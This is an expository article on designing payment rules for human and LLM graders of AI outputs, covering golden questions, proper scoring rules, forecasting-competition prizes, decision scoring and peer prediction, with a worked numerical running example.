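# Combining independent graders' judgements of AI outputs when graders are paid by results

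## Paid graders of AI outputs and what their pay depends on

A grader is a person or an AI model that judges the quality of an AI system's output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Companies that build AI systems and customers who buy work from them rely on these judgements. Many graders gain or lose depending on what they report, so whoever pays them has to set the pay so that careful, honest grading is their best choice. The payer then has to combine several graders' reports into one verdict that is less biased than any single report.

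### The uses of grading

Much grading is done to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a grader sees a request with two candidate answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the graders' choices therefore carry over into the reward model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, observe that engineering teams usually treat this data as a gold standard, although its quality depends on an honor code or cumbersome expert checks.

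Developers also grade outputs to measure a model, for example to find out whether a new version answers legal questions better than the old one. The grader is often a large language model, called an LLM judge. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat training these judges as a core part of how developers refine their models, since the same judge can serve as an evaluator and as a reward model.

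A more recent use of grades is in payment, where a grade can decide whether an AI agent gets any money for a service it sells. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets out the simplest version. A client locks the price in escrow, a provider submits the work, and one evaluator marks the job as completed or rejected. The money goes to the provider if the job is marked completed and back to the client if it is rejected.

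### Hired people, LLM judges and network participants

Hired graders vary widely in skill and pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which recounts reporting by Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. A survey of 160 American data workers, published by the trade union CWA, found a median wage of $15 an hour.

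An LLM judge receives no money, but a training reward takes the place of pay. The training algorithm gives each attempt a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. *J1* (2025), a method for training judges, gives a reward of 1 for a verdict that picks the better of two answers and 0 for any other verdict. A stricter version gives the 1 only if the judge is right when shown the two answers in both orders, so that favouring whichever answer comes first is not rewarded. Hong and colleagues call rewards of this kind the dominant approach, but see a weakness in basing them only on the final verdict, with no separate credit for choosing the right criteria.

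This parallel lets developers borrow payment rules from economics. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use the payments from one such rule as a training signal for language models. If honest answers maximise the expected payment, training on that payment should push a model towards honest answers. But training makes many small adjustments, and may settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. A payment rule also has no effect on a judge whose weights no longer change, unless the judge works out how to raise its score while reasoning.

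Some graders work in open networks, which anyone who meets the entry conditions can join. In Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own tokens, "miners" do the work and "validators" grade it. According to Learn Bittensor's *Validator*, each subnet (a market for one kind of work) admits up to 64 validators by default, and the places go to those with the most stake (tokens committed to the subnet). Of the tokens a subnet pays out, about 41% go to validators, 41% to miners and 18% to the subnet's owner.

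### What pay can depend on

The simplest arrangement is flat pay, a fixed payment that does not depend on what the grader reports. It gives a grader no financial reason to lie, but also none to make an effort. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that if forming a judgement takes any effort and that effort earns nothing extra, a grader who cares only about pay will not make it. People often make an effort anyway. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, mention that eBay users left feedback on more than half of the transactions in a large sample without being paid for it.

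An hourly wage is close to flat pay because it doesn't vary with a grader's reports, but the employer can still turn away people whose work looks poor. When OpenAI recruited hourly graders for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

Pay that does vary with the reports can depend on four things.

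A grader's pay can depend on how their reports compare with known right answers. Payers make this comparison using golden questions, which are items with known answers mixed in unmarked among the rest. Liu and colleagues study a contract with a base payment and a bonus that the grader earns only if their results on the golden questions pass a statistical test. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers simpler forms, such as a fixed sum for each correct output, or for each correct output within a random sample that the payer checks. If graders report probabilities, the payer can use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which graders maximise their expected pay by stating their true beliefs. Right answers are difficult to find because two sensible people may prefer different replies to the same request, in which case the "known" answer may be only the payer's opinion.

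**Other graders' reports.** Where nobody knows the right answer, the payer can compare graders with one another. The obvious method is to pay for agreement, but this can reward dishonest reports. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so paying the buyer to match the next customer's rating encourages them to hide the bad experience. Peer prediction, a family of subtler payment rules for scoring reports against one another, is meant to fix this. Bittensor relies on a form of agreement. Lui and Sun (2025) describe how the network takes a median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and reduces the rewards of validators who deviate from the consensus. Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* presents this as an incentive for honest evaluations that "predict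 the eventual convergence of other validators' evaluations". But evaluating honestly and predicting other validators' evaluations are different aims, and Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of payment systems for AI agents, conclude that the Bittensor design does not establish honest reporting as a validator's best strategy.

A payer can score some judgements against a later outcome. An analyst's rating of a share can be compared with its later price, and a grader's opinion of a software change could be compared with whether the change later caused a fault. Lehmann notes that the payer need not check every case. With a proper scoring rule, honest reporting remains the best choice even when the chance of a check is small, although the expected reward shrinks with that chance. Outcomes are less helpful when they arrive too late to motivate anyone, or when nobody can trace them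 to a particular grader. Liu and colleagues consider the second problem decisive for RLHF, because developers train on data from many people and models, and the quality of the final model reveals little about one person's work. An outcome can also depend on the report itself. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an admissions committee member with an effective veto can always make a negative rating come true.

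**The verdict itself.** A grader has a stake in the verdict if they gain or lose from the combined judgement, apart from any pay for accuracy. Payers rarely choose this as a method of payment, and it usually follows from who the grader is. Under ERC-8183, the client may act as evaluator, and a client who rejects sound work gets the money back. An outside evaluator may take a bribe from the provider. Sun and colleagues reason that an evaluator who has posted no deposit risks only future earnings from grading, so a newly created account may be cheap to bribe even when the job is worth a lot. Most theory on paying for honest reports leaves out such cases. As Lehmann says, it assumes that graders do not care what the payer does with the information, and graders who do care need different mechanisms.

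### Too little effort and slanted reports

Two terms help separate the ways grading goes wrong. A grader's signal is what the grader privately concludes after looking at an output. The report is the judgement the grader submits, and it is all the payer sees.

Too little effort makes a grader's judgements less informative. In a simple model by Liu and colleagues, the grader chooses what share of the items to judge attentively and picks at random on the rest. The payer cannot observe that share. In practice, a grader in a hurry may instead do something systematic, such as approving everything or preferring the longer answer. An easily seen feature, such as length, that can replace real judgement is called a cheap signal.

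A slanted report departs from the signal in a particular direction. Miller and colleagues mention graders who want to be nice, fear retaliation, have conflicts of interest or wish to make a good impression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds ideological motives, and argues that the way a developer recruits and pays graders determines which preferences it observes. The signal itself can also be slanted, without dishonesty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and graders prefer fluent but wrong answers. A grader who makes these errors may still report the signal faithfully, in which case better incentives for honesty would not correct the slant.

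The usual remedy for unreliable graders is to ask several of them and take an average or a vote. Whether this works depends on how their errors are related. Suppose that graders score answers out of 100, and that each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that all the graders share, and an individual error. If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, the typical error they leave in the average is divided by the square root of the number of graders, but the shared bias stays the same. For example, if individual errors are typically 20 points and every grader overrates long answers by 8 points, the average of 100 graders has a random error of about 2 points but still rates long answers 8 points too high, and adding more graders would only make the payer more confident in that wrong score.

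There is evidence that human graders' errors lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the graders who answered most inconsistently from two RLHF datasets. The majority's view of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Close votes could explain some of the flips, but the mean ratings also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and they should have stayed roughly the same if the errors cancelled out. LLM judges share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent voters. Adding graders does not always fix this. Sun and colleagues construct panels in which each grader errs on 20% of items, any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.4, and the majority is wrong at least 8% of the time, however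 many graders join.

### Equilibrium and incentive compatibility

When a grader's pay depends on what other graders report, the grader's best report depends on what the others are likely to do. In game theory, a strategy is a plan that assigns a report to each possible signal, such as "report what I see" or "always report acceptable". A best response is a strategy that gives the grader the highest expected pay, given the others' strategies. In an equilibrium, every grader is playing a best response, so no one can raise their expected pay by changing strategy alone.

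An equilibrium can be uninformative. Miller and colleagues point out that if reports bring no payment, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, including honest reporting and complete nonsense, because no grader can gain or lose by switching. Paying graders for agreeing with each other can also create an equilibrium in which they all report without regard to quality, and each would lose by being the only honest one.

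A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a grader's best choice, given stated assumptions about the other graders. With a proper scoring rule and a known answer, honesty is best whatever the other graders do, provided that the grader only wants the highest expected pay. Under rules that compare graders with one another, honesty is typically best only if the other graders are honest too. Such a rule can be incentive compatible and still have an uninformative equilibrium alongside the honest one.

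### A running example

The sections on theory reuse the numbers in this example. A payer wants to know which of a large set of AI answers are acceptable, and 60% of them are. A careful grader reads each answer and receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is acceptable. A lazy grader says "acceptable" every time without reading and is right 60% of the time. For 100 typical answers, the careful grader's signals are as follows.

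| True quality | Signal "acceptable" | Signal "unacceptable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Unacceptable | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

A careful grader who finds an output acceptable should therefore be about 86% sure that it is (48 of 56), and one who finds it unacceptable should be about 73% sure (32 of 44).

The example also assumes that careful graders' signals are independent once the answer's true quality is fixed. If one careful grader misjudges a given answer, another is no more likely than usual to misjudge it, though the two will often agree because both are responding to the same answer. Under this assumption, a majority vote of three careful graders reaches the right verdict on 89.6% of answers, a vote of five on 94.2% and a vote of nine on 98.0%.

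A panel made up only of lazy graders is right 60% of the time, whatever its size, because its members all give the same verdicts and are wrong about the same 40 answers in every 100. In a panel of three careful graders, replacing one with a lazy grader lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 83.2%. Replacing a second lowers it to 60%, because the two lazy graders always vote the same way and so form a majority.

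Under flat pay, careful and lazy graders earn the same, but the lazy ones do less work. When a grader approves everything, the payer cannot tell why from the reports alone. A grader who studied every answer but took a bribe from the provider to approve them all submits the same reports as one who approved them all without looking.

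## Theory of paying against known answers and later outcomes

### Spot checks

A payer who knows the right answers to some items can pay graders for getting those items right. Suppose the extra time and attention needed to judge an item carefully are worth c to the grader, the payer checks a random share s of the items, and each correct checked answer earns b. In the running example, a careful grader is right 80% of the time and a lazy one 60%, so care raises a grader's expected pay by s × b × (0.8 − 0.6) per item. A grader who wants only money will take care if this increase is at least c. If c is 2 cents and the payer checks 5% of items, b has to be at least $2.

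At that rate, a careful grader earns 8 cents per item on average and a lazy one earns 6 cents, so the payer spends 8 cents on work that costs the grader 2 cents. Deducting money for wrong answers would reduce the payer's spending, but graders may refuse work on which they can lose money.

The necessary bonus depends on how much more accurate careful grading is than the best shortcut. If graders could be right 75% of the time by looking only at an answer's length, care would add only 5 percentage points and b would rise to $8. If care added nothing, no bonus would be large enough. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder, and suggest that quality bonuses help only on such tasks.

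A payer can also make a shortcut less profitable by changing the mix of golden questions. If half of them have unacceptable answers, instead of the usual 40%, a grader who approves everything gets only half of them right, and b falls to $1.33. If all of them have unacceptable answers, b falls to $0.50. However, a grader who discovered this would answer "unacceptable" whenever an item looked like a test.

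The grader's own estimate of s matters, not the true figure. Ho and colleagues therefore extend the usual economic model of hired work to include workers' beliefs about how good their work must be to earn the payment. In their model, even a fixed payment gives workers some reason to take care if the platform lets the payer refuse poor work.

### A bonus for passing a test

Liu and colleagues analyse their contract, in which the bonus depends on the golden questions as a whole. They use a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of hiring someone whose effort the employer cannot see. The grader chooses an effort level θ. In one version, θ is the share of items the grader judges attentively. In another, the grader looks at every item, and θ determines how closely the choices follow the real difference in quality, from a coin toss at 0 to the ideal at 1. As effort rises, the burden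 on the grader grows at an increasing rate and the benefit to the developer grows at a decreasing rate.

The developer estimates the grader's effort, θ, as the level that makes the grader's answers to n golden questions most probable. The grader gets the bonus if this estimate passes the test. The developer cannot dictate the best level of effort, θ*, so the contract has to make θ* the grader's own choice. This costs more than dictating it would, because a diligent grader can fail through bad luck, and graders who dislike risk want compensation for that. If the grader passes with probability P, the variance of the test result is P(1 − P), which measures how much luck remains.

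Liu and colleagues prove that some contract leads the grader to choose θ* with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, and that no contract can guarantee a faster rate. If effort were fixed, the variance would fall exponentially as n grew. At the slower rate, raising n from 25 to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

The rate is slow because graders adjust their effort to the test. If the pass mark is 70%, a fully careful grader who is right 80% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of failing a test of 100 questions, and about a one-in-a-million chance of failing a test of 400. On the longer test, the grader can do less work at little risk. Someone who reads three-quarters of the answers and approves the rest unread is right 75% of the time, and still fails only about 1% of the time. As the test gets longer, the most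 profitable level of effort falls until expected accuracy is close to the pass mark, where chance still affects whether the grader passes. A developer who wants full care therefore has to set the pass mark close to a careful grader's expected score, which means some careful graders will miss the bonus.

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing golden questions. The right answer should be highly certain, because if thoughtful people split evenly on a question, its answers can't be used to tell a thoughtful grader from one who picks at random. The questions should also have the same format as the other items and come from the same distribution, so that graders behave the same way on both. They suggest using from a few tens to a hundred questions, since graders can more easily defeat a check that relies on very few.

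To find suitable questions among many thousands of items, they use a reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. They select the items for which this probability is furthest from one half, and human experts can then remove any that look doubtful. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of items about which it was most certain. (They also tried such questions on paid graders, as the section on human experiments describes.)

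This agreement is good evidence that the selected items have clear answers, but it doesn't show that graders must read the items to answer correctly. If people and the reward model both favour long answers, the longer answer may win in many of the most certain items, and a grader who compares only the lengths would pass. The two criteria also conflict. Items with very certain answers are probably easier than the rest, so a grader may do well on them with less care than ordinary items need.

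### Paying for stated probabilities

A verdict of "acceptable" does not tell the payer whether the grader was 51% or 99% sure. To find out, the payer can ask for a probability and pay according to a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. Let q be the reported probability that the output is acceptable, and let x be 1 if it turns out to be acceptable and 0 if not. The score is 1 − (x − q)². A grader whose true belief is p then has an expected score of

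1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

The report q appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when q equals the grader's true belief p and positive otherwise. The grader therefore does best only by reporting p.

In the running example, a careful grader's belief after an "acceptable" signal is 0.857. Some possible reports have these results:

| Report | Score if acceptable | Score if unacceptable | Expected score at a belief of 0.857 |
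|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.910 | 0.510 | 0.853 |
| 0.857 | 0.980 | 0.265 | 0.878 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.857 |

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and the choice among them affects which grader scores higher. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasts, 0.9 and 0.51. The quadratic rule gives 0.51 the higher expected score, whereas the spherical rule, which is also proper, gives 0.9 the higher expected score.

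The choice of scoring rule also affects effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an expert who can flip a coin, at a cost for each flip, before forecasting how it will land. The expert does best to report the resulting belief honestly under every proper rule, but the number of flips worth paying for depends on the rule. In the running example, a careful grader expects 0.844 per item under the quadratic rule and a lazy grader who always reports 0.6 expects 0.76, so care is worth 0.084. Paying 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one has the same range but makes care worth 0.2. If 5% of items are checked and care costs 2 cents per item, a perfect quadratic score must pay about $4.75 to make care worthwhile, while a correct verdict must pay $2. The quadratic rule gives the payer more detailed reports, but the payer must put more money at stake for the same care.

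Honesty remains best when the payer checks only some of the items. If the payer checks each item with probability v and pays nothing for the others, the grader's expected pay is v times the expected score, and multiplying every option by the same number does not change which is best. Lehmann observes that a payer could obtain honest forecasts of whether ten scientific studies will replicate, as long as there is some chance that someone will try to replicate at least one of them. But if v is 5%, reporting 0.857 earns 0.0439 on average and reporting 1 earns 0.0429, a difference of only 0.001, and the payer would have to multiply the scores by 20 to restore the original difference of 0.02.

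### Prizes for the best grader

Organisations often rank people and reward only those at the top, instead of paying everyone by score. Witkowski and colleagues mention that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and involves fewer transactions. But a scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy when graders are each paid by score can encourage them to exaggerate when only the highest scorer is paid.

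Suppose that two graders both believe an output has a 0.857 probability of being acceptable, and that the one with the higher quadratic score on it wins a prize. If both report honestly, they tie and each has a 50% chance of winning. A grader who instead reports 1 beats an honest rival whenever the output is acceptable, and so has an 86% chance of winning. Lying lowers the grader's expected score from 0.878 to 0.857, but the prize depends only on which score is higher.

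Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show that the best forecaster may even have no chance of winning by reporting honestly. In one example, an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice can win only by reporting 0 or 1. Contestants do behave strategically in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results on the data science platform Kaggle said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes.

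Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that this problem can persist even when a contest covers many items and luck matters less. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing, so they always report 0.5. If the true probabilities are all 0.9 or 0.1, and there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 0.7 and 0.3 than by reporting anything close to the truth.

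The reason is that a forecaster who is far ahead wants to protect the lead. Reports of 0.5 always score 0.75. Honest reports of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.99 when the likelier outcome happens and 0.19 when it doesn't, so the informed forecaster beats those who report 0.5 only if the likelier outcome happens in more than 70% of events. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.91 and 0.51, which lowers the threshold to 60%. Hedging therefore lowers the expected score but makes losing less likely. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be approximately honest if each believes they have a chance of winning and is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and the outcomes. These conditions can fail when there are very many items, because the better contestant's lead is then safe.

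The known fixes involve chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically always makes honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser adds 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others, so each contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with their own proper score. In the earlier two-grader example, each grader has a 50% chance if both are honest, and a grader who switches to reporting 1 lowers their own chance to 49%.

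A single lottery often picks the wrong person, since even a perfect forecaster among n contestants wins with probability at most 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery for each item and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the items are independent, the best contestant wins almost certainly once there are enough of them, but the original guarantee required about a million items to find a nearly optimal forecaster among 100. Frongillo and colleagues reduced the requirement so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants. They also showed that a different method needs far fewer items, with the requirement growing only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. This method uses a machine learning algorithm to make each contestant's chance of winning respond gradually to the scores, so that no small change in a report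 can swing the result. Contestants may still shade their reports slightly, but any report further than a set distance from their true belief is a mistake, whatever their rivals do. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) studies this kind of approximate honesty for items whose outcomes are related, as the quality of several answers from one AI model might be.

A payer who wants good judgements more than a ranking can avoid the problem by paying each grader for their own score.

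### Outcomes that the payer never sees

Random checks preserve honesty because the chance of a check does not depend on the grader's report. When graders are paid on later outcomes, their reports often affect whether the outcome is seen. For example, a payer who uses only the outputs that graders approve will see how those turn out, but will never learn whether a rejected output would have been fine.

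Suppose the payer gives a grader $1 for each approved output that works and nothing otherwise. After an "unacceptable" signal, an output still has a 27% chance of working, so approving it earns 27 cents on average and rejecting it earns nothing. The grader therefore earns the most by approving everything. If the payer instead offers a fixed wage and deducts $1 for each approved output that fails, the grader earns the most by rejecting everything.

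Using the gain and the loss together solves this problem. If an approved output brings the grader $1 when it works and costs $1 when it fails, approval is worth an average of 71 cents after an "acceptable" signal and minus 45 cents after an "unacceptable" one. Since rejections pay nothing, the grader does best by reporting honestly. Care is also worthwhile, because a careful grader earns an average of 40 cents per item, while one who approves everything earns 20. The payer can add a flat dollar for every item so that no grader owes money.

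Payment for stated probabilities needs a similar adjustment. Suppose that the payer uses only outputs with a reported probability of at least 0.5, pays for those by the quadratic rule, and pays nothing for the rest. A grader who believes that an output has a 0.27 probability of being acceptable would earn nothing by saying so, but would be sure of earning 0.75 by reporting 0.5. Paying 0.75 for each discarded output removes this temptation. All reports below 0.5 then earn the same amount, so the grader has a reason to reveal that an output is probably bad, but not how likely it is to be bad.

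This solution works because discarding an output has a known result. The problem is harder if the payer must choose between options whose results are all uncertain. Suppose that answer A would work with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.1. The grader knows this, and the payer uses whichever answer has the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the grader is honest, the payer uses A, and the grader's expected score is 0.76. If the grader reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the payer uses B, and the expected score is 0.91, because B's failure is easy to predict. The false forecast about A is not penalised, because nobody finds out how A would have done.

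Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe the same difficulty when an expert's pay depends on improving an earlier forecast. In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The existing forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert instead claims that wind is hopeless, the company will choose solar, and the expert will be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

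Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts about every option can be strictly best for the grader in such a setting only if the payer gives each option some chance of being chosen. The payer can take an ordinary proper score for the chosen option, divide it by the probability of choosing that option, and pay the grader the result. In the example of A and B, the payer might use the answer with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The grader's expected pay is then the sum of the expected scores for both answers, just as if the payer had tested both. Honest forecasts earn 1.67 on average, while reporting 0 for A earns 1.31.

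The drawback is that the payer must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. The payer can make this as rare as they like, but the payments grow as the chance shrinks. If an option with a 1% chance of being chosen is chosen, its ordinary score is multiplied by 100. This drawback may matter less in grading AI outputs, where a payer can often examine a rejected output without using it. The payer could have an expert review a random 5% of rejected outputs and multiply the grader's pay for those outputs by 20. This would have the same effect on the grader's incentives, provided that the expert's review is as reliable as the outcome.

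A payer who always follows the advice can obtain less information. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its result. It shows that any reward for predicting details of the result would tempt the expert to recommend predictable options over good ones. The payer can strictly encourage only the best recommendation and an honest estimate of its value. Every payment rule that does this amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the payer's project. The $1 gain or loss on approved outputs is a simple example. With several experts, the rule must also prevent anyone from profiting when the project goes badly.

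Another solution uses two expert graders. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes an earlier result by Hudson in which each expert is paid their own score for the chosen option minus the other's score. An expert gains nothing by steering the payer towards an easily predicted option, because that raises both scores equally. If the experts have the same beliefs, the payer chooses the best option in every equilibrium. The experts have a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen option, but at most a weak one to be honest about the others.

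Hudson and colleagues extend this approach to a grader who decides what to mention. A short report saves the payer time but may leave out a flaw that would have changed the decision. They prove that no payment rule can generally make a single grader provide just the information the decision needs. The rule would have to pay the most for the shortest sufficient report, but the payer cannot tell whether a short report is sufficient. With two graders, the payer can reward the second for adding a detail that changes the decision and penalise the first, so the first does best to include everything that matters and nothing else.

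*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who also care which option the payer chooses. The section on graders who gain from the verdict also covers this case.

### Risk, recognisable checks and wrong answers

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting maximises a grader's expected payment, but graders aim for that only if they are indifferent to risk. *Dual Scoring* (2019) points out that people in experiments generally are not. A cautious grader will move a report towards 0.5, where the quadratic score is the same whatever the outcome. A grader who values money according to its square root, so that four times the payment is only twice as good, would report about 0.79 instead of an honest 0.857. The contract studied by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, relies on graders disliking risk. If they did not, one golden question would be enough in theory, because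 uncertainty about the bonus would cost the developer nothing.

A payer can make graders' attitudes to risk irrelevant by paying them in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. The only possible results are winning and losing, so a grader wants the highest chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues note that their lotteries have this advantage, although graders still have to understand that honesty improves their chances.

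Graders must also be unable to recognise the golden questions. In the spot-check example, a grader who could identify all of them would take care on those and approve everything else unread. Partial recognition raises the bonus needed to make care worthwhile on the other items. If graders recognise 25 of the 50 golden questions in a set of 1,000 items, only 25 of the remaining 975 items are checks, and the bonus needed rises from $2 to about $3.90.

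Finally, the payer's golden answers have to be right. Random mistakes weaken the incentive to grade carefully but don't reverse it. If 10% of the golden answers are wrong at random, a careful grader matches 74% of them and a lazy one 58%, and the necessary bonus rises to $2.50. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If the person who wrote the golden answers favoured long replies, graders can earn more by doing the same, even if they privately disagree. They then all have a reason to make the same error, so averaging their reports would not remove it.

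## Theory of paying for agreement with other graders

Without a known answer or a later outcome, the payer can judge graders' reports only by comparing them with one another. Peer prediction rules base pay on these comparisons and are meant to make honest reports earn more than careless ones.

Researchers call these rules "truthful" in three senses. Under some rules, honesty is an equilibrium, but another equilibrium may pay every grader more. Under others, honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, so graders cannot gain by settling together on some other behaviour. Under a third kind, honesty is dominant, meaning it is best for each grader whatever the others do. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, points out that even when honesty is dominant, graders might all earn more by being dishonest together.

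### Plain agreement

The simplest rule pays 1 if two graders' reports match and 0 if they don't. In the running example, two careful and honest graders give these reports on 100 typical answers:

| | Second grader: "acceptable" | Second grader: "unacceptable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: "acceptable" | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| First grader: "unacceptable" | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

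Two careful graders agree on 68% of answers. A grader who approves everything would match a careful partner on only 56%, so honest grading is an equilibrium here. But two graders who both approve everything agree on 100% of answers, which is also an equilibrium and pays them more for less work.

Honesty stops being an equilibrium when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) give the condition for plain agreement, which is that whatever signal a grader receives, the other grader is most likely to receive the same one. Suppose that 90% of answers are acceptable instead of 60%. A careful grader who finds an answer unacceptable should still expect a 62% chance that another careful grader will approve it, and so earns more on average by approving it too. In this example, the condition fails once more than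 80% of answers are acceptable.

The rule also discourages graders from using unusual knowledge. Lehmann gives the example of someone labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx, who does better to write "lynx" because few other people will recognise the species.

### Predicting another grader's report

Miller and colleagues solve the problem of unpopular reports by paying a grader for how well their report predicts another grader's verdict, instead of for agreeing with it. The payer picks another grader as a reference and uses the first grader's report to calculate the probability that the reference grader will approve the output. The payer then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule (the quadratic rule in the examples below), using the reference grader's verdict in place of the right answer.

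When 90% of answers are acceptable, the payer turns a report of "acceptable" into a 78% forecast that the reference grader will approve the answer, and a report of "unacceptable" into a 62% forecast. A grader who finds an answer unacceptable also puts the chance of approval at 62%, so an honest report makes the payer use the grader's own forecast. The grader's expected score is 0.763 for reporting honestly and 0.735 for reporting "acceptable". The grader therefore does better by being honest, even when expecting the reference grader to disagree.

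This works only if different signals lead to different forecasts, which Miller and colleagues show is almost always true. The more demanding assumption is that the payer knows how common each level of quality is and how graders' signals depend on quality, and that the graders share these beliefs.

The payer can encourage effort by scaling up all the scores. If 60% of answers are acceptable and the partner is careful, a careful grader expects a score of 0.784, while one who approves everything expects 0.730. If care costs the grader 2 cents per answer, a perfect score must be worth at least about 37 cents to make up for it.

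Miller and colleagues also show that the payer can balance the budget by subtracting from each grader's score the score of another grader, chosen so that the first cannot influence it. The average gain is then zero, so graders who know they are less accurate than the rest expect to lose money and may not take part. If graders report in sequence and each is scored against the next, the last grader has no one to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. The grader before then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. The payer can prevent this by keeping the last few reports secret until all of them are in and scoring those graders against one another in a ring.

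However, honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium under this rule. When 90% of answers are acceptable, honest graders average 0.813 each, but graders who all approve everything average 0.953. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that this is unavoidable in the simplest setting. With two graders, one item and yes-or-no signals, any rule that uses only the graders' verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

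Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, asks for more than a verdict. Each grader also predicts what share of the others will give each verdict, so the payer no longer needs to know the probabilities. A grader who gives verdict k scores

ln(x<sub>k</sub> / y<sub>k</sub>) + α Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub> ln(p<sub>j</sub> / x<sub>j</sub>).

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the share of graders who gave verdict j, y<sub>j</sub> is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted, p<sub>j</sub> is this grader's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards verdicts that are more common than the graders predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

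A grader who holds a view usually expects it to be more common than other people do, and so has reason to think that others underestimate how common it is. Suppose again that 90% of answers are acceptable. When an answer is unacceptable, 80% of careful graders say so, but graders typically predict that only 34% will. Those who say so earn ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85, from the first term. A grader with an "unacceptable" signal cannot be sure that the answer is unacceptable, but still expects to earn 0.13 from the first term by answering honestly and to lose 0.31 by approving the answer.

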